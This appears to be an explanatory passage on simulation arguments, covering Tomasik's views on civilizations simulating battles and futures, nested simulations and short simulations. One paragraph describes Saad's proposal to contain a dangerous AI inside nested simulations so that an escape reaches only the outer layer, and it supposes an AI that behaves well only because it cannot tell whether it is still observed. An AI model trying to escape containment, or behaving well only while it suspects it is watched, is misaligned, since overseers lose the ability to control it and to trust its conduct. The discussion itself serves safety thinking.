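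Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes civilizations that simulate many of their own possible futures and many hypothetical battles with their rivals. He compares this to how game-playing programs try out many sequences of moves to see where they lead. The simulated battles might need to be detailed to be accurate, so the soldiers in them could be conscious. He expects civilizations to find better planning methods, but doubts that they will ever stop using simulations.

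None of these scenarios depends on nesting. A civilization that simulated a million battles, each with a million conscious soldiers, would create a trillion minds at depth 1. Nesting would add more minds only if the simulated commanders ran detailed battle simulations of their own.

Saad discusses nested simulations as a safety measure. Researchers could test a dangerous AI in a simulation inside another simulation, so that if it escaped, it would only reach the outer one. If the AI couldn't be sure it had reached the real world, it would also have a reason to keep behaving well after its release.

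In a 2016 essay, Tomasik expects most simulations of our period to be short, which makes helping people and animals now more important relative to helping those in the far future, because the help takes place in every copy. One objection is that a universe with unlimited computing power might contain long simulations instead, perhaps of every possible history of a universe with our physical laws. Tomasik replies that civilizations inside those histories would probably run simulations of their own, and that most copies of us would be in these nested simulations.

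Tomasik calls the scenario extremely speculative, and it depends on small simulations being plentiful. A simulation of our century takes far less computation than the full history of a universe, so a civilization inside such a history could run a great many of them. Even with limited computing power, the nested copies could outnumber the others if each took little enough computation, but he doesn't estimate how little.
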